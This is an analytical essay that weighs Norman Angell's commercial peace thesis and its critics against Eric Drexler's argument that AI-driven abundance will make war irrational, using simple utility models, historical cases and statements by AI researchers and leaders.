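# Commercial Peace Theory as a Precedent for the Claim That AI Abundance Will Prevent War

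## What the commercial peace and AI abundance arguments claim

Commercial peace is the claim that trade between states makes war between them less likely. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that commerce softens relations between peoples, and the most famous later statement of the idea is Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1909). Some AI researchers and company leaders now make a related claim, the abundance argument. They expect AI to increase total resources so much that fighting over shares of them becomes irrational. Both arguments depend on whether a war becomes unlikely when it would destroy more wealth than it could win.

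Two states are economically interdependent when each would bear real costs from losing its economic ties with the other. Capitalist peace is a broader claim than commercial peace. It holds that developed market economies, open capital markets or contract-based economies make states less likely to fight, apart from any effect of democracy. The political scientist Erik Gartzke gave this claim its best-known statistical form in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), which found that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states are all associated with fewer military disputes, and that they account for the peacefulness other researchers credit to democracy. The abundance argument often presupposes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans.

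### Three ways wealth could discourage war

Writers on trade, growth and peace often merge three mechanisms that depend on different conditions. Any one of them can fail while the others hold.

The oldest argument is that trade makes war more costly. Suppose country A buys 2 percent of what it consumes from country B, and a war between them would stop most of that trade. In *Trade in the shadow of war*, Thoenig (2024) estimated the opportunity cost of war, the consumption a country gives up by going from peace to war. With his settings for a large war between equals, each percentage point of consumption bought from the enemy adds a little under half a point to the loss. A would therefore lose about 0.9 percent of its consumption from the broken trade with B. If A bought 20 percent of its consumption from B, it would lose about 9 percent, and its leaders would have a much stronger reason to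 settle.

These losses come on top of the destruction caused by the war itself, which Thoenig sets at 8 percent of productivity. Using 2018 trade data, he estimated the total loss from a war between the United States and China at 10 percent of consumption for the United States and 7.9 percent for China. China's figure is below the 8 percent baseline because imports from third countries partly make up for the fall in its own production. The mechanism therefore depends on trade with the prospective enemy, since trade with other countries can make a war easier to bear.

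The argument also depends on war interrupting trade. Thoenig takes his figure for the loss of trade from the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, who found that trade between belligerents fell by 85 percent in the wars of 1870 to 1997. A study that covered only the years after 1950, and counted smaller clashes as well as wars, found a fall of about 38 percent. Fighting between Russia and Ukraine began in 2014. Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from 25.7 percent in 2012 to 9.9 percent in 2016, but Russia remained Ukraine's largest trading partner. In *The paradox of wartime commerce*, Grinberg (2026) disputes the assumption that trade stops in wartime. If leaders expect to keep trading during a war, the threat of losing that trade restrains them less.

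Another mechanism depends on how much of a country's wealth is seizable, meaning that a conqueror can capture and use it, as with land or minerals. Suppose country B earns 100 units a year and occupying it would cost country A 30. If 80 of the 100 come from mines that A's own crews can work, A takes the 80 and comes out 50 ahead. If the 80 come from engineers, banks and software firms, A has to keep skilled people working and lenders willing to lend. If three quarters of that income disappears because staff leave and lenders withdraw, A collects only 20 and ends up 10 behind. In a 2005 chapter for the Cato Institute, Gartzke traced to Angell the idea that development changes production in ways that make raiding and conquest unprofitable.

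This second example doesn't require A and B to trade with each other. Two countries that don't trade may each find the other not worth conquering, and two close trading partners may still have an oilfield between them that either could seize and run. Evidence that trade reduces conflict is therefore not evidence about whether conquest is worthwhile, or vice versa.

The abundance argument relies mainly on a third mechanism, in which an extra share of resources is worth less when the total is larger. Dividing a fixed stock of resources is zero-sum, since whatever one side gains the other loses. When the stock grows, some new divisions become Pareto-preferred to the present one, meaning that at least one party is better off and no one is worse off. Both sides then have something to gain from peace, but each may still want the bigger portion. The argument therefore appeals to diminishing marginal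 utility, the tendency of each extra unit of a resource to be worth less to someone who already has more. This is often modeled with logarithmic utility, which gives every doubling of wealth the same value. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* illustrates the model with an example in which going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Let A and B each hold half of a stock of 1, and let a war give the winner 0.9 and the loser 0.1, leaving destruction aside. With logarithmic utility, A does better by fighting only if its chance of winning exceeds

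ln(peace ÷ defeat) ÷ ln(victory ÷ defeat) = ln 5 ÷ ln 9, or about 73 percent.

If AI multiplies the stock by a thousand, peace offers each side 500. Suppose victory would bring A 900 and defeat would leave it with the half unit it has today. The chance of victory A needs for war to be worthwhile then rises to ln 1,000 ÷ ln 1,800, or about 92 percent. This is the intuition behind the abundance argument, which Drexler (2018) put as "you don't get much if you win" in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

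The result depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept a tenth of the enlarged stock, 100 units, the required chance would fall back to 73 percent, because logarithmic utility responds only to ratios. In this model, the thousandfold growth deters A because A could lose it in a war. Growth would remove the motive for war more directly if 500 units satisfied all of A's wants.

This mechanism does not apply to positional goods, such as status or relative power, whose value depends on having more of them than others do. Increasing the total cannot make each country stronger than the other. The essay on Paretotopian goal alignment concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

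### From "war does not pay" to "war will not happen"

If all three mechanisms work, they support the claim that war is unprofitable. The claim that leaders know this is stronger, and the claim that war will therefore not happen is stronger still. People who argue from the first claim to the last usually don't notice that each step needs new evidence.

Even the weakest claim can mean either that war destroys wealth overall or that it fails to enrich the victor. In the example of the mines, B loses 80 and A nets 50, so the war destroys wealth overall but still enriches the country that starts it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, pointed out that as long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have been better off reaching the same outcome without it. That is true of nearly every war in history, including the profitable ones. Angell made the second, much stronger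 claim, that even complete victory would fail to enrich the victor. Showing that war reduces total wealth doesn't establish this, because the victor's gain depends on what it can carry off.

The claim that leaders know war does not pay is about their beliefs as well as economics. Angell's thesis was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". Alex de Waal, in the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, notes that later writers have widely misreported Angell as saying that war could not occur. Angell thought peace would come only once people generally recognized the futility of war. One of his chapter summaries reads, "Not the facts, but men's belief about facts, shapes their conduct." Trade figures and bond prices bear on whether war pays, but finding out whether a government knew that it did not requires evidence of what its members read, feared and told each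 other. They may have badly misjudged the costs. Christopher Blattman, in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, attributes Russia's invasion of Ukraine partly to President Vladimir Putin and his advisers grossly underestimating how hard the war would be.

Some leaders who know the costs of war may fight anyway because they do not bear those costs themselves. Fearon lists this among the standard explanations of war, since a ruler can enjoy the benefits of victory while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs, and Blattman considers it a main reason why unchecked autocrats are more prone to fight. Other leaders, and whole populations, accept the costs for something they value more than consumption. Blattman's example is the Ukrainians, who refused serious limits on their sovereignty although they at first seemed the weaker side. That choice does not seem irrational, and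 it would be odd to expect a richer Ukraine to have chosen differently.

Fearon was most interested in the harder case of leaders who calculate correctly and care about their states' interests. Because war destroys lives and resources, there will normally be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He found two convincing explanations for why they fail to reach it. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal that would suit them but one cannot credibly promise to keep it later. In both cases, trade and abundance give the sides more to lose if they fail to settle. Whether they also make threats easier to read or promises easier to believe is a separate question, and *Economic Interdependence and Conflict*, a survey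 of research on these mechanisms, recommends the effect of economic ties on commitment problems as a priority for future work.

The cost of war still matters. Blattman argues that the costlier a war would be, the harder both sides work to avoid it, and that for every war fought, rivals have settled a thousand other disputes by discussion and concession. If he is right, showing that war does not pay makes peace more likely. How much more likely is an empirical question, and a lower chance of war is still far from a guarantee that war will not happen.

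### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model can establish what follows from its assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Fearon's model shows that the fact that war is costly does not by itself explain peace or war. Thoenig calculated that in 2018 economic costs alone were enough to guarantee a peaceful end to any dispute between the United States and China, but he set every non-economic motive to zero. The guarantee would no longer hold if the two countries together were willing to give up 1.6 percent of consumption to go to war. The same exercise gave a dispute between Russia and Ukraine a 94 percent chance of peaceful settlement, four years before the full-scale invasion. One war cannot refute a probability of 94 percent, but it is a reason not to treat such a number as a forecast.

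Historical cases show what leaders believed about trade and conquest and whether those beliefs affected their decisions, which the models leave out. This makes them the best evidence on the step from war's costs to leaders' knowledge of them. But the cases are a selective sample, because historians write about the crises that ended in war. Blattman objects that the supposed causes they find there, such as nationalism, poor judgment and large stocks of weapons, are just as common in crises that ended peacefully. A single war between trading partners disproves the claim that such wars cannot happen, but it is weak evidence on whether trade had made that war, or others like it, less probable.

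Statistical studies usually treat each pair of states in each year (a dyad-year) as one observation and examine which pairs fought. Fewer than 150 wars between states since 1815 have met the usual threshold of 1,000 military deaths, which is too few to give much precision. Most studies therefore count militarized interstate disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of force between states. A factor that reduces disputes such as naval incidents may not reduce great-power wars.

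Causation is also hard to isolate, because war suppresses trade, and political alignment and distance affect both. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, got around this by using the spread of air freight, which cut transport costs most between countries connected by long, roundabout sea routes. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an account of the results co-written by one of the researchers, doubling trade between two countries lowers their probability of military conflict by roughly 30 percent. This effect is large and good evidence that trade matters, but it is an average. Thoenig counts about 1.9 recorded disputes per hundred dyad-years since 1816 between states less than 1,000 kilometers apart. A 30 percent cut would leave about 1.3.

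The abundance argument is also hard to test statistically, because the situation it describes has never occurred. World output has typically grown by around 3.5 percent a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes about two centuries. No data set includes leaders who expected a thousandfold increase within their own planning horizon. Findings about rich and poor countries can inform a guess about how such leaders would behave, but that guess extrapolates far beyond the data.

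Studying the current rivalry between the United States and China avoids some of this distance, since these states matter most for AI and their governments are making the relevant decisions now. It can show whether they treat dependence as a reason for restraint or as a weapon. China's tighter licensing of rare earth exports since 2023, for instance, is direct evidence of its use as a weapon. SCCEI's *U.S.-China Economic Interdependence Has Shifted, Not Disappeared*, a Stanford research brief, warns that falling bilateral trade can hide continued reliance through supply chains and foreign-owned factories. The larger limitation is that the outcome is still unknown, and continued peace between the two countries would be equally consistent with commercial peace theory and nuclear deterrence.

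## Norman Angell and earlier writers on trade and war

The claim that trade favors peace was 160 years old when Norman Angell took it up, and earlier writers had given quite different reasons for it. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He saw no such effect on individuals, and thought commerce made people within a trading nation more calculating toward one another.

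In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant called money perhaps the most dependable power at a state's disposal, and expected governments to prevent wars out of financial interest, whatever their morals. He thought peace also required republican constitutions, under which the citizens who would bear the burdens of a war must consent to it, and a federation of free states.

Richard Cobden, a British manufacturer and member of Parliament, turned the idea into a political program. He led the campaign against tariffs on imported grain, which Parliament repealed in 1846, and expected free trade to draw nations together and remove the motive for large empires, armies and navies. He argued that warships could not win customers because buyers go to whoever sells cheapest. In 1860, amid British fears of a French invasion, he negotiated a treaty that cut tariffs between the two countries.

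Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, argued in a six-volume study of 1898 that magazine rifles, smokeless powder and quick-firing artillery gave entrenched defenders such an advantage that neither side could win quickly. The armies would dig in, and the war would go on until hunger, bankruptcy or revolution ended it. An English edition was titled *Is War Now Impossible?*, and Bloch answered that a war between great powers had become impossible except as suicide. In a footnote, Angell praised the mass of statistics in Bloch's work and remarked that it covered different ground from his own. Angell asked what a country would gain from a great war even if it won, which Bloch doubted any country could do without unbearable losses.

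### Why conquest would not pay

Angell, an English journalist and the Paris editor of the *Daily Mail*, published a pamphlet called *Europe's Optical Illusion* in November 1909 and enlarged it into *The Great Illusion* the next year. Britain and Germany were then competing to build battleships. Frederic Harrison, who had opposed militarism for forty years, warned in *The Times* that a German invasion would destroy British trade and the means of feeding forty million people. Angell noticed that peace campaigners, who compared war to theft and appealed to conscience, shared the militarists' premise that victory brings wealth. He set out to show that a modern conqueror gains no wealth from victory.

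Angell's main example of annexation was Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany took from France in 1871. A critic in the *Daily Mail* put the province's cash value at $330 million and its potential revenue at $40 million a year. Angell replied that the inhabitants still owned their property. The province paid the imperial treasury about $5.6 million a year, at the same rate per head as Prussia, and he argued that a modern state spends what it collects from a territory on that territory. Germany had acquired the wealth of Alsace-Lorraine together with the people who owned it, which he compared to multiplying a number by x and then dividing by x. He added that Londoners would be no richer if their city annexed the county of Hertford.

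Angell offered bond prices as evidence that investors understood that conquest could not transfer wealth. Belgium's 3 percent bonds stood at 96 and Germany's at 82, while Norway's 3.5 percent bonds stood at 102 and Russia's at 81. If conquest could transfer wealth, lenders should have worried most about the states least able to defend themselves. But bond prices also depend on how much a government has borrowed and how likely it is to repay, and treaties protected Belgium's neutrality. Angell answered the objection about treaties by distinguishing political from economic security. Germany might well end Dutch independence, he wrote, but every financier in Europe knew that it would have to leave Dutch wealth untouched.

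Angell based his argument on credit. He imagined a German army looting the Bank of England. Because the Bank was banker to all the other British banks, depositors would rush to withdraw their money and every bank would suspend payment. Foreigners who held bills payable in London would find them worthless. Borrowing costs would jump in other capitals, share prices would fall, and German trade, which relied heavily on London credit, would suffer too. German financiers would then press their own government to respect private property in England. He reckoned that Germany would lose many times what its army took, because the Bank's store of gold was small compared with the damage to credit.

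Seizing property more permanent than gold would fail in a similar way. If Britain annexed Hamburg and confiscated its companies, their shares would become worthless. German banks holding those shares as collateral would fail, including some that owed money in London. Nobody would buy the property, or lend against it at a reasonable rate, after Britain had canceled the owners' titles. Britain would have to give the titles back to get any use from the city.

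Angell could point to a real case of financial contagion. A crisis in New York in 1907 drove the Bank of England's lending rate to 7 percent, and London drew gold from seventeen countries to meet the American demand. But those countries were at peace with one another. A war would cut many credit links as soon as it began, so an army that reached London months later would do less damage to its own country's credit by plundering the city. The risk of contagion therefore gives a government a stronger reason to avoid starting a war than to avoid plunder once it is winning.

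A victor could also demand cash, as Germany did after defeating France in 1871. France paid an indemnity of 5 billion francs. Angell argued that the money harmed Germany by raising prices, which handicapped its exporters and drew in cheaper French goods, and by feeding a speculative boom that ended in the crash of 1873. Through 1875 the bank rate was 3 percent in Paris and between 4 and 6 percent in Berlin. From 1872 to 1877 deposits in state savings banks fell by about a fifth in Germany and rose by about a fifth in France. In 1879 Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, said that Germany was "slowly bleeding to death".

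These figures make it hard to believe that the indemnity enriched Germany, but they do not show that it caused the slump, which also struck several other countries. Angell's fallback argument is more persuasive. He wrote that even if every mark had kept its full value, Germany had since spent at least as much on arms to avoid paying the money back.

Angell also thought colonies were not worth conquering. Canada put tariffs on British goods and claimed the right to stay out of Britain's wars. If Germany conquered Canada, Germans would still have to pay for Canadian wheat. Britain had spent $1.25 billion fighting the Boer republics of South Africa, and one of its grievances was their treatment of British Indians. After winning, it let the self-governing Transvaal enforce the same rules against Indians.

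Canada and the Transvaal, however, had parliaments that could refuse London's demands. Angell claimed that colonies under direct British rule were not "sensibly different", but he gave far less evidence for this. He also accepted that conquest had once been profitable, since the Romans took slaves and early colonizers took precious metals from peoples who could not keep them out. He applied his thesis only to "fully civilized" rivals in fully occupied territory, where he believed the division of labor and credit had left little wealth that a conqueror could seize. Later occupations of industrial countries tested that belief.

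### What Angell predicted

In May 1915 the *New York Times* wrote that Angell's books had tried to prove that modern economic conditions made war impossible, and that ten nations at war had shown him wrong. Angell replied within two days that he had never written such a book. *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (Wyne, 2014) collects this and other denials, and shows that Angell was complaining soon after the first edition came out that people read him as saying war was impossible.

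Angell's 1915 denial that he had thought war impossible matches what he wrote before the war. In the 1913 edition he insisted that ignorance of the facts made war "not only possible, but extremely likely". In a letter to the press that March, he also called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". He refused to recommend cutting the British war budget "by a single sovereign" while European beliefs stayed as they were.

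The outbreak of war in 1914 is consistent with Angell's forecast, but it is not evidence about whether a victor would profit. The forecast is also hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any war on the illusion that conquest pays. A government that shared Angell's view of the costs and fought anyway would be much better evidence against him.

Angell was partly responsible for the misreading. His biographer Martin Ceadel, whom Wyne quotes, blames "loose and alarmist language" for leading readers to think that the illusion in the title was the likelihood of war. Throughout the economic chapters, Angell called confiscation, tribute and the capture of trade "impossible", and a hasty reader could easily think he meant war as well. He quoted, without objection, a French financial paper's claim that economic solidarity had helped to prevent a Franco-German war over Morocco. He also wrote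 of "man's irresistible drift away from conflict", which sounds like a forecast of peace despite his qualifications elsewhere.

Viscount Esher, an admirer of the book and a courtier who had helped to reform the British Army, was even less careful. He lectured on its lessons and told a military audience that war was becoming more improbable every day. The line most damaging to Angell comes from the writer Jacob Heilbrunn, who says Angell announced in 1914 that there would "never be another war between European powers". Wyne repeats the line without tracing it to an original source. If it is genuine, Angell contradicted what he had published a year earlier, but this would not change the book's argument.

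### Contemporary objections

Many critics thought that Angell's economic argument, whether or not it was correct, missed the causes of war. The Spectator, a London weekly, objected in 1910 that both sides had fought the American Civil War without hope of material gain, and that almost all the great modern wars had non-material grounds. Alfred Mahan, an American admiral and the leading theorist of sea power, made a similar objection in 1912. He wrote that nations were "under no illusion as to the unprofitableness of war in itself", and that to explain the world by self-interest alone was to describe a world that did not exist. According to The Spectator (1912), he also rejected the claim that victory never brings financial gain.

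Angell answered that Mahan himself had written, only four years earlier, that it was vain to expect nations to act consistently from any motive but interest. This was a fair point, but it did not settle who was right. Angell's better reply used Mahan's own comparison of human motives to bronze, which is made of copper and tin. Angell argued that bronze requires both metals, so removing the hope of profit would change relations between states even if every other motive survived. This is a sound defense of the modest claim that there would be less war.

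He then tried to deal with the other motives. He argued that a nation's interest includes the health, housing and education of its people, so it cannot be cleanly separated from morality. He also argued that no army could represent one creed against another, because Catholics and Protestants, or socialists and their opponents, now lived side by side in every country. Europeans, he noted, had already given up wars of religion. The American Civil War, his critics' favorite example, counts against this argument, because Americans divided over slavery within a single country still formed rival governments and armies.

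The Balkan War of 1912, in which four small states attacked the Ottoman Empire, brought Angell new criticism. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, mocked those who had called the danger of war an illusion, and the *Review of Reviews* announced Angell's "débâcle". Angell replied the same year with a book, *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*. In articles he reprinted in the 1913 edition of *The Great Illusion*, he argued that the Ottoman rulers had lived by taxing conquered peoples, and that the region had never developed the dense commercial ties of Western Europe. This argument is consistent with his theory, but it concedes that conquest could still provide a living in parts of Europe, including the region where the crisis that led to the First World War began.

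Robert Blatchford, a socialist journalist who campaigned for British rearmament, made a more practical objection. Even if Angell was right, Blatchford wrote, the theory could prevent war only if rulers, diplomats, financiers and workers believed it. Angell agreed and said this was why he was trying to persuade them. People had stopped burning witches once they stopped believing in witchcraft. But Europe took generations to give up that belief, and the naval race left much less time.

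On July 1, 1914, three days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo, the British general Barrow (1914) challenged, in *The Fallacies of 'The Great Illusion'*, the idea that military power had become futile. Angell's usual answer to soldiers who made this complaint was that force could stop an aggressor but could not enrich one. He had already used it against Mahan, who credited Britain's commercial lead in the Napoleonic Wars to its control of the sea. Angell replied that British trade had prospered because the navy kept Napoleon from attacking it, and that it would have prospered more without a hostile Napoleon.

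The most useful correction to Angell came from Jones (1915), who shared his conclusion. In *The Economics of War and Conquest*, Jones complained that the dispute over false or unprovable assertions had obscured a simpler point that nobody could contest. He argued that a war of conquest may bring some economic gain, but that the expected gain is worth considerably less than the war costs. This is easier to defend than Angell's claim that the conqueror gets nothing, and it is enough to show that a great war is a bad investment. But it makes the answer depend on the cost of the war, so a rich province that surrendered without much fighting could be worth taking on Jones's reasoning, though not on Angell's.

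### Collective security after 1918

Before the war, Angell had seen a problem that persuasion could not easily solve. A British critic once asked him whether Britain should be stronger or weaker than its enemy. Angell replied that the last time he was asked that question, it was by Germans in Berlin, and wondered what he should have told them. Two rivals cannot both be stronger, so if each insists on superiority, they will keep arming until they fight. He advised keeping up defenses for the time being and educating the public in both countries, so that neither had a reason to attack.

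After 1918 Angell held to his economic thesis and defended it in a sequel, *The Fruits of Victory* (1921), but his view of how to secure peace changed. He became a leading figure in the League of Nations Union, which campaigned in Britain for the League. A 1933 edition of *The Great Illusion* added the case for collective security, an arrangement in which states promise to act together against any of them that attacks another. He won the 1933 Nobel Peace Prize, and from the mid-1930s he campaigned for joint resistance to Germany, Italy and Japan. In 1940 he went to the United States to argue for supporting Britain in the war.

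Collective security offered a solution to the problem Angell had met in Berlin. If many states pool their strength against whichever one attacks, each can be safe without being stronger than its neighbor. In the prewar book, he had already quoted a suggestion that the powers collectively guarantee one another's territory, as several had recently done for Denmark and Holland, but he used it mainly as a debating point against militarists. By the 1930s, collective security was central to his program.

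In his 1935 Nobel lecture, which Wyne quotes, Angell called for destructive forms of nationalism to come under the control of "conscious intelligence and of social organization". In *The Great Illusion*, he had relied mostly on intelligence. Adding social organization moved him closer to Kant, who had wanted a federation of states as well as commerce.

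## The argument that AI abundance makes conflict irrational

Angell denied that a conqueror could carry off the wealth of a modern country. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that AI could make a conflict not worth fighting even if the winner took 90 percent of everything. He set out the argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London, and developed it in a 2024 essay of the same title.

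Paretotopia is Drexler's name for futures in which almost everyone is better off than now. He expects AI to make such futures attainable by automating research and development, including research on AI itself, and then production. Rivals who all saw how much they stood to gain would share a goal even if they still distrusted one another.

### From a fixed stock to a thousandfold expansion

Drexler's model has two actors, A and B, who might be individuals, companies or states. Each holds half of a single unit of resources. While the total is fixed, A and B want opposite things. This remains true if they measure utility instead of quantity, although B may then lose more than A gains.

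Suppose the total grows by half, to 1.5. An equal split would give each side 0.75, so both could gain from an agreement. A could still do better by grabbing more than half. If it took all the growth, it would have 1 and B would stay at 0.5. If it took 90 percent of the total, it would have 1.35 and B would have 0.15, less than a third of what B has today. Drexler concludes that an expansion of 50 percent, though large for short-term growth, leaves strong incentives for greed.

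After a thousandfold expansion, an equal split gives each side 500 units. If A takes 90 percent of the total, A gets 900 and B gets 100, which is 200 times what B started with. B does much worse if A takes all the growth, because B then has only its original half unit. In the smaller expansion, the 90 percent split was the worse outcome for B. The order switches when the total passes 5 units, because a tenth of 5 is the half unit B already has.

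Logarithmic utility in effect counts doublings. In the smaller expansion, an equal split was worth about 0.6 of a doubling to A, and moving from half to 90 percent was worth another 0.85, more than the gain from sharing. In the thousandfold expansion, an equal split takes A from 0.5 to 500, which is about ten doublings, and moving from 500 to 900 adds the same 0.85. The larger slice looks small there only in comparison with what A gains by sharing.

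Drexler then adds the risk of conflict. An actor that tries to take nearly everything will meet opposition, while one that aims for a division others find reasonably fair is more likely to win their support. In the talk he concluded that this risk makes the expected value of trying to grab everything negative. He did not put probabilities on success or failure, but the odds needed to justify the attempt are easy to calculate from the model.

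### How good the odds would have to be

The earlier example, in which A chose between a certain half of the total and a gamble on 90 percent of it, can be worked out for any total. If the gamble fails, A is left with the 0.5 it has today. Writing T for the total, A should gamble only if its chance of success exceeds

ln(T) ÷ ln(1.8 × T).

The numerator is A's gain from sharing, and the denominator is its gain from a successful grab, both measured from what A holds now. The last column of the table shows the same choice when a failed grab leaves A with 10 percent of the enlarged total.

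| Total | Equal share | 90 percent share | Chance needed if failure leaves 0.5 | Chance needed if failure leaves 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 41% | 73% |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 80% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 92% | 73% |

If failure leaves A with 0.5, the calculation supports Drexler's argument. With no growth, A risks nothing by gambling, and after a 50 percent expansion it should gamble even when it will probably fail. After a thousandfold expansion, it should refuse unless it is nearly sure to win. Most of this change happens by the time resources have grown tenfold, when the chance of success needed to justify gambling is already 80 percent, so the argument doesn't require a thousandfold expansion. It does depend on diminishing marginal utility, because if A valued every unit equally, the required chance after a thousandfold expansion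 would be only about 56 percent.

When the loser keeps a tenth of the total, growth doesn't change the chance of winning that A needs, because only the ratios matter. Milder defeats make the gamble easier to justify. If the winner took 70 percent and left the loser 30, A would need about a 60 percent chance of winning, again at any total. This makes it awkward to combine Drexler's argument with Angell's, because Angell thought modern victors had to let the defeated keep their property. If he was right, the loss from defeat is smaller, as well as the gain from victory.

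The 92 percent figure therefore depends on A losing the whole expansion if its grab fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest a reason this might happen. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They argue that decision-makers who knew this was coming might care much more about managing the period well, and so enlarging the total, than about getting a slightly bigger share. A struggle over shares might stop the expansion altogether, for instance through a war that destroyed the necessary factories and computers. If A's grab failed in this way, A would be no better off than it is today.

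On this reading, A should turn down even a guaranteed 90 percent of the enlarged total if the struggle to secure it added more than about 8 percentage points to the chance that the expansion never happened. With an expansion of only 50 percent, A could accept an added risk of up to 59 points. This is probably the best version of the abundance argument because it doesn't assume a harsh victor, though it does assume that conflict could easily stop the expansion. If growth would continue through a conflict, perhaps because the fighting was limited or far from the main centers of production, the 73 percent column is the better guide.

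Drexler also mentions that conflict could bring global destruction, which would leave A with less than it has now. If a failed grab left A with a tenth of its present holdings, A would need an 80 percent chance of success to justify the attempt if there were no growth, and a 94 percent chance after a thousandfold expansion. Most of the deterrence in this case comes from the destructiveness of war, which nuclear-armed states already face, and abundance adds only 14 percentage points.

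The model also raises doubt about whether B would resist greed, as Drexler's warning that greed is risky assumes. If A demands 900 of the 1,000 units, B can accept the other 100 and be 200 times richer than before. If B fights for an equal share and failure would leave it with its original half unit, it should fight only if its chance of success is at least 77 percent. A may work this out and make the demand. The result would still be peace, but the division would be much less fair than the one Drexler expects self-interest to produce.

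### The starting point

Drexler makes a different argument in a footnote to the essay, and it works even if the loser keeps a share. He doubts that real people have logarithmic utility, which would make them value every doubling of their money equally. He thinks most people with $100,000 a year to spend would care far more about doubling that income than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. He infers that the value of an outcome to a person depends on their situation when they judge it.

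One way to quantify this intuition is to score an actor's satisfaction as x ÷ (x + 0.5), where x is the actor's wealth. Today's holdings score 0.5, and no amount of wealth can score more than 1. Taking 90 percent of the total instead of half raises A's score by 0.13 after a 50 percent expansion, but by only 0.0004 after a thousandfold expansion. Almost any other harm from fighting, such as a small chance of being killed, would outweigh that smaller gain, even if A took everything.

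Making A more averse to risk does not have this effect. With a utility of −1/x, which penalizes losses more heavily than logarithmic utility does, A would need a 90 percent chance of success instead of 73 percent when the loser keeps a tenth, but that figure would still be the same at every total. The abundance argument depends on people reaching a point where they hardly want more, which is a stronger assumption than diminishing marginal utility.

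Drexler's evidence for it is a judgment about what most people would want for their own consumption. That judgment seems right, but a government weighing a war may want resources for security or influence, and it is much harder to say how much of those would be enough. A's starting point also changes, so after ten years with 500 units, it may find doubling its wealth as attractive as it does today. A bargain over shares would therefore be easiest to reach before the expansion, but A might not keep it afterward, which is a commitment problem.

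### What has to be in place first

Drexler writes that the prospect of abundance can change incentives only if people understand it in advance. A leader who expects ordinary growth faces the choice at the top of the table, even if a thousandfold expansion is coming. In 2018 he thought governments would not take the idea seriously. He proposed that experts from different countries work on it in unofficial talks, preparing draft agreements and contingency plans. When events discredited business as usual, governments would then have an alternative ready, and each would know that the others knew of it.

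This condition may be easier to meet than it looks. Suppose a leader expects growth of 50 percent, rules out a thousandfold expansion, and would forfeit the growth if a grab failed. The grab would need about a 41 percent chance of success to be justified. If the leader instead gave the thousandfold expansion a 10 percent chance, and failure would forfeit that too, the threshold would rise to about 64 percent. With a 50 percent chance of the thousandfold expansion, it would be 86 percent. Leaders would not have to be convinced of Drexler's forecast, as long as they thought it was a serious possibility and that a conflict would put the expansion at risk.

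Drexler also assumes that leaders in effect make a single decision about the whole expansion. In the footnote about doubling an income, he stresses that a series of small decisions is different. The arithmetic supports this distinction. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If A looked only one doubling ahead, and would lose only that doubling if a grab failed, it would need a 54 percent chance of success at each step and would never face the 92 percent threshold.

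The faster growth is, the more closely events would resemble a single decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once robots replace human labor in manufacturing, output could double every few years or even months. If output doubled every two years, a thousandfold expansion would take about twenty years, and several successive governments might each have a chance to seek a larger share. If it doubled every two months, the expansion would take less than two years. One set of leaders might well see that as a single choice, and they would also have very little time to negotiate.

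Drexler gives the least support for one of his conditions, defensive stability, in which states can protect what they have even from a richer rival. He proposes building systems that are effective in defense and useless for attack. He wants these to provide an escape from the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations look threatening to the other and set off an arms race. He asserts that defensive stability is possible even when resources are very unequal, and that one actor's wealth need not threaten another's security. He calls the subject central to reaching a Paretotopia but does not treat it fully.

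Without that treatment, there is reason to doubt that defensive technology would be stabilizing. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a nuclear-armed state with an effective missile defense could strike first without fearing retaliation. A power that expected its rival to build such a defense might feel pressure to attack before the defense was ready. They also note that drone swarms currently cost much less to build and operate than to defend against. Drexler could reply that the right systems would protect all sides at once. But rivals would then have to agree on those systems and deploy them together, which requires some of the cooperation that abundance is supposed to make possible.

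Even if all these conditions held, Drexler would not expect every motive for war to disappear. He thinks some goods, such as software, will cause less conflict because one person's use of them leaves as much for everyone else. He also suggested in the talk that abundance could end poverty without changing who is richer than whom. Billionaires would build starships, while the poorest would have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their present rank, but not people or countries that want to rise.

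Drexler traces war back to tribal competition for land, but he adds that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become causes of conflict in their own right. Even if competition for resources vanished completely, he writes, "its effects would persist indefinitely." His claim is therefore about one cause of war, and he does not estimate how much that cause contributes to modern wars.

### Statements by AI leaders and researchers

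Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave a simpler version of the argument in an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He described a future of "radical abundance" in which AI helps to develop fusion power, better batteries and superconductors. Energy would then cost almost nothing, so countries short of water could desalinate seawater, and cheap rocket fuel would make asteroid mining possible. He said that limited resources ultimately make things zero-sum, which is "a major source of conflict", though not the only one.

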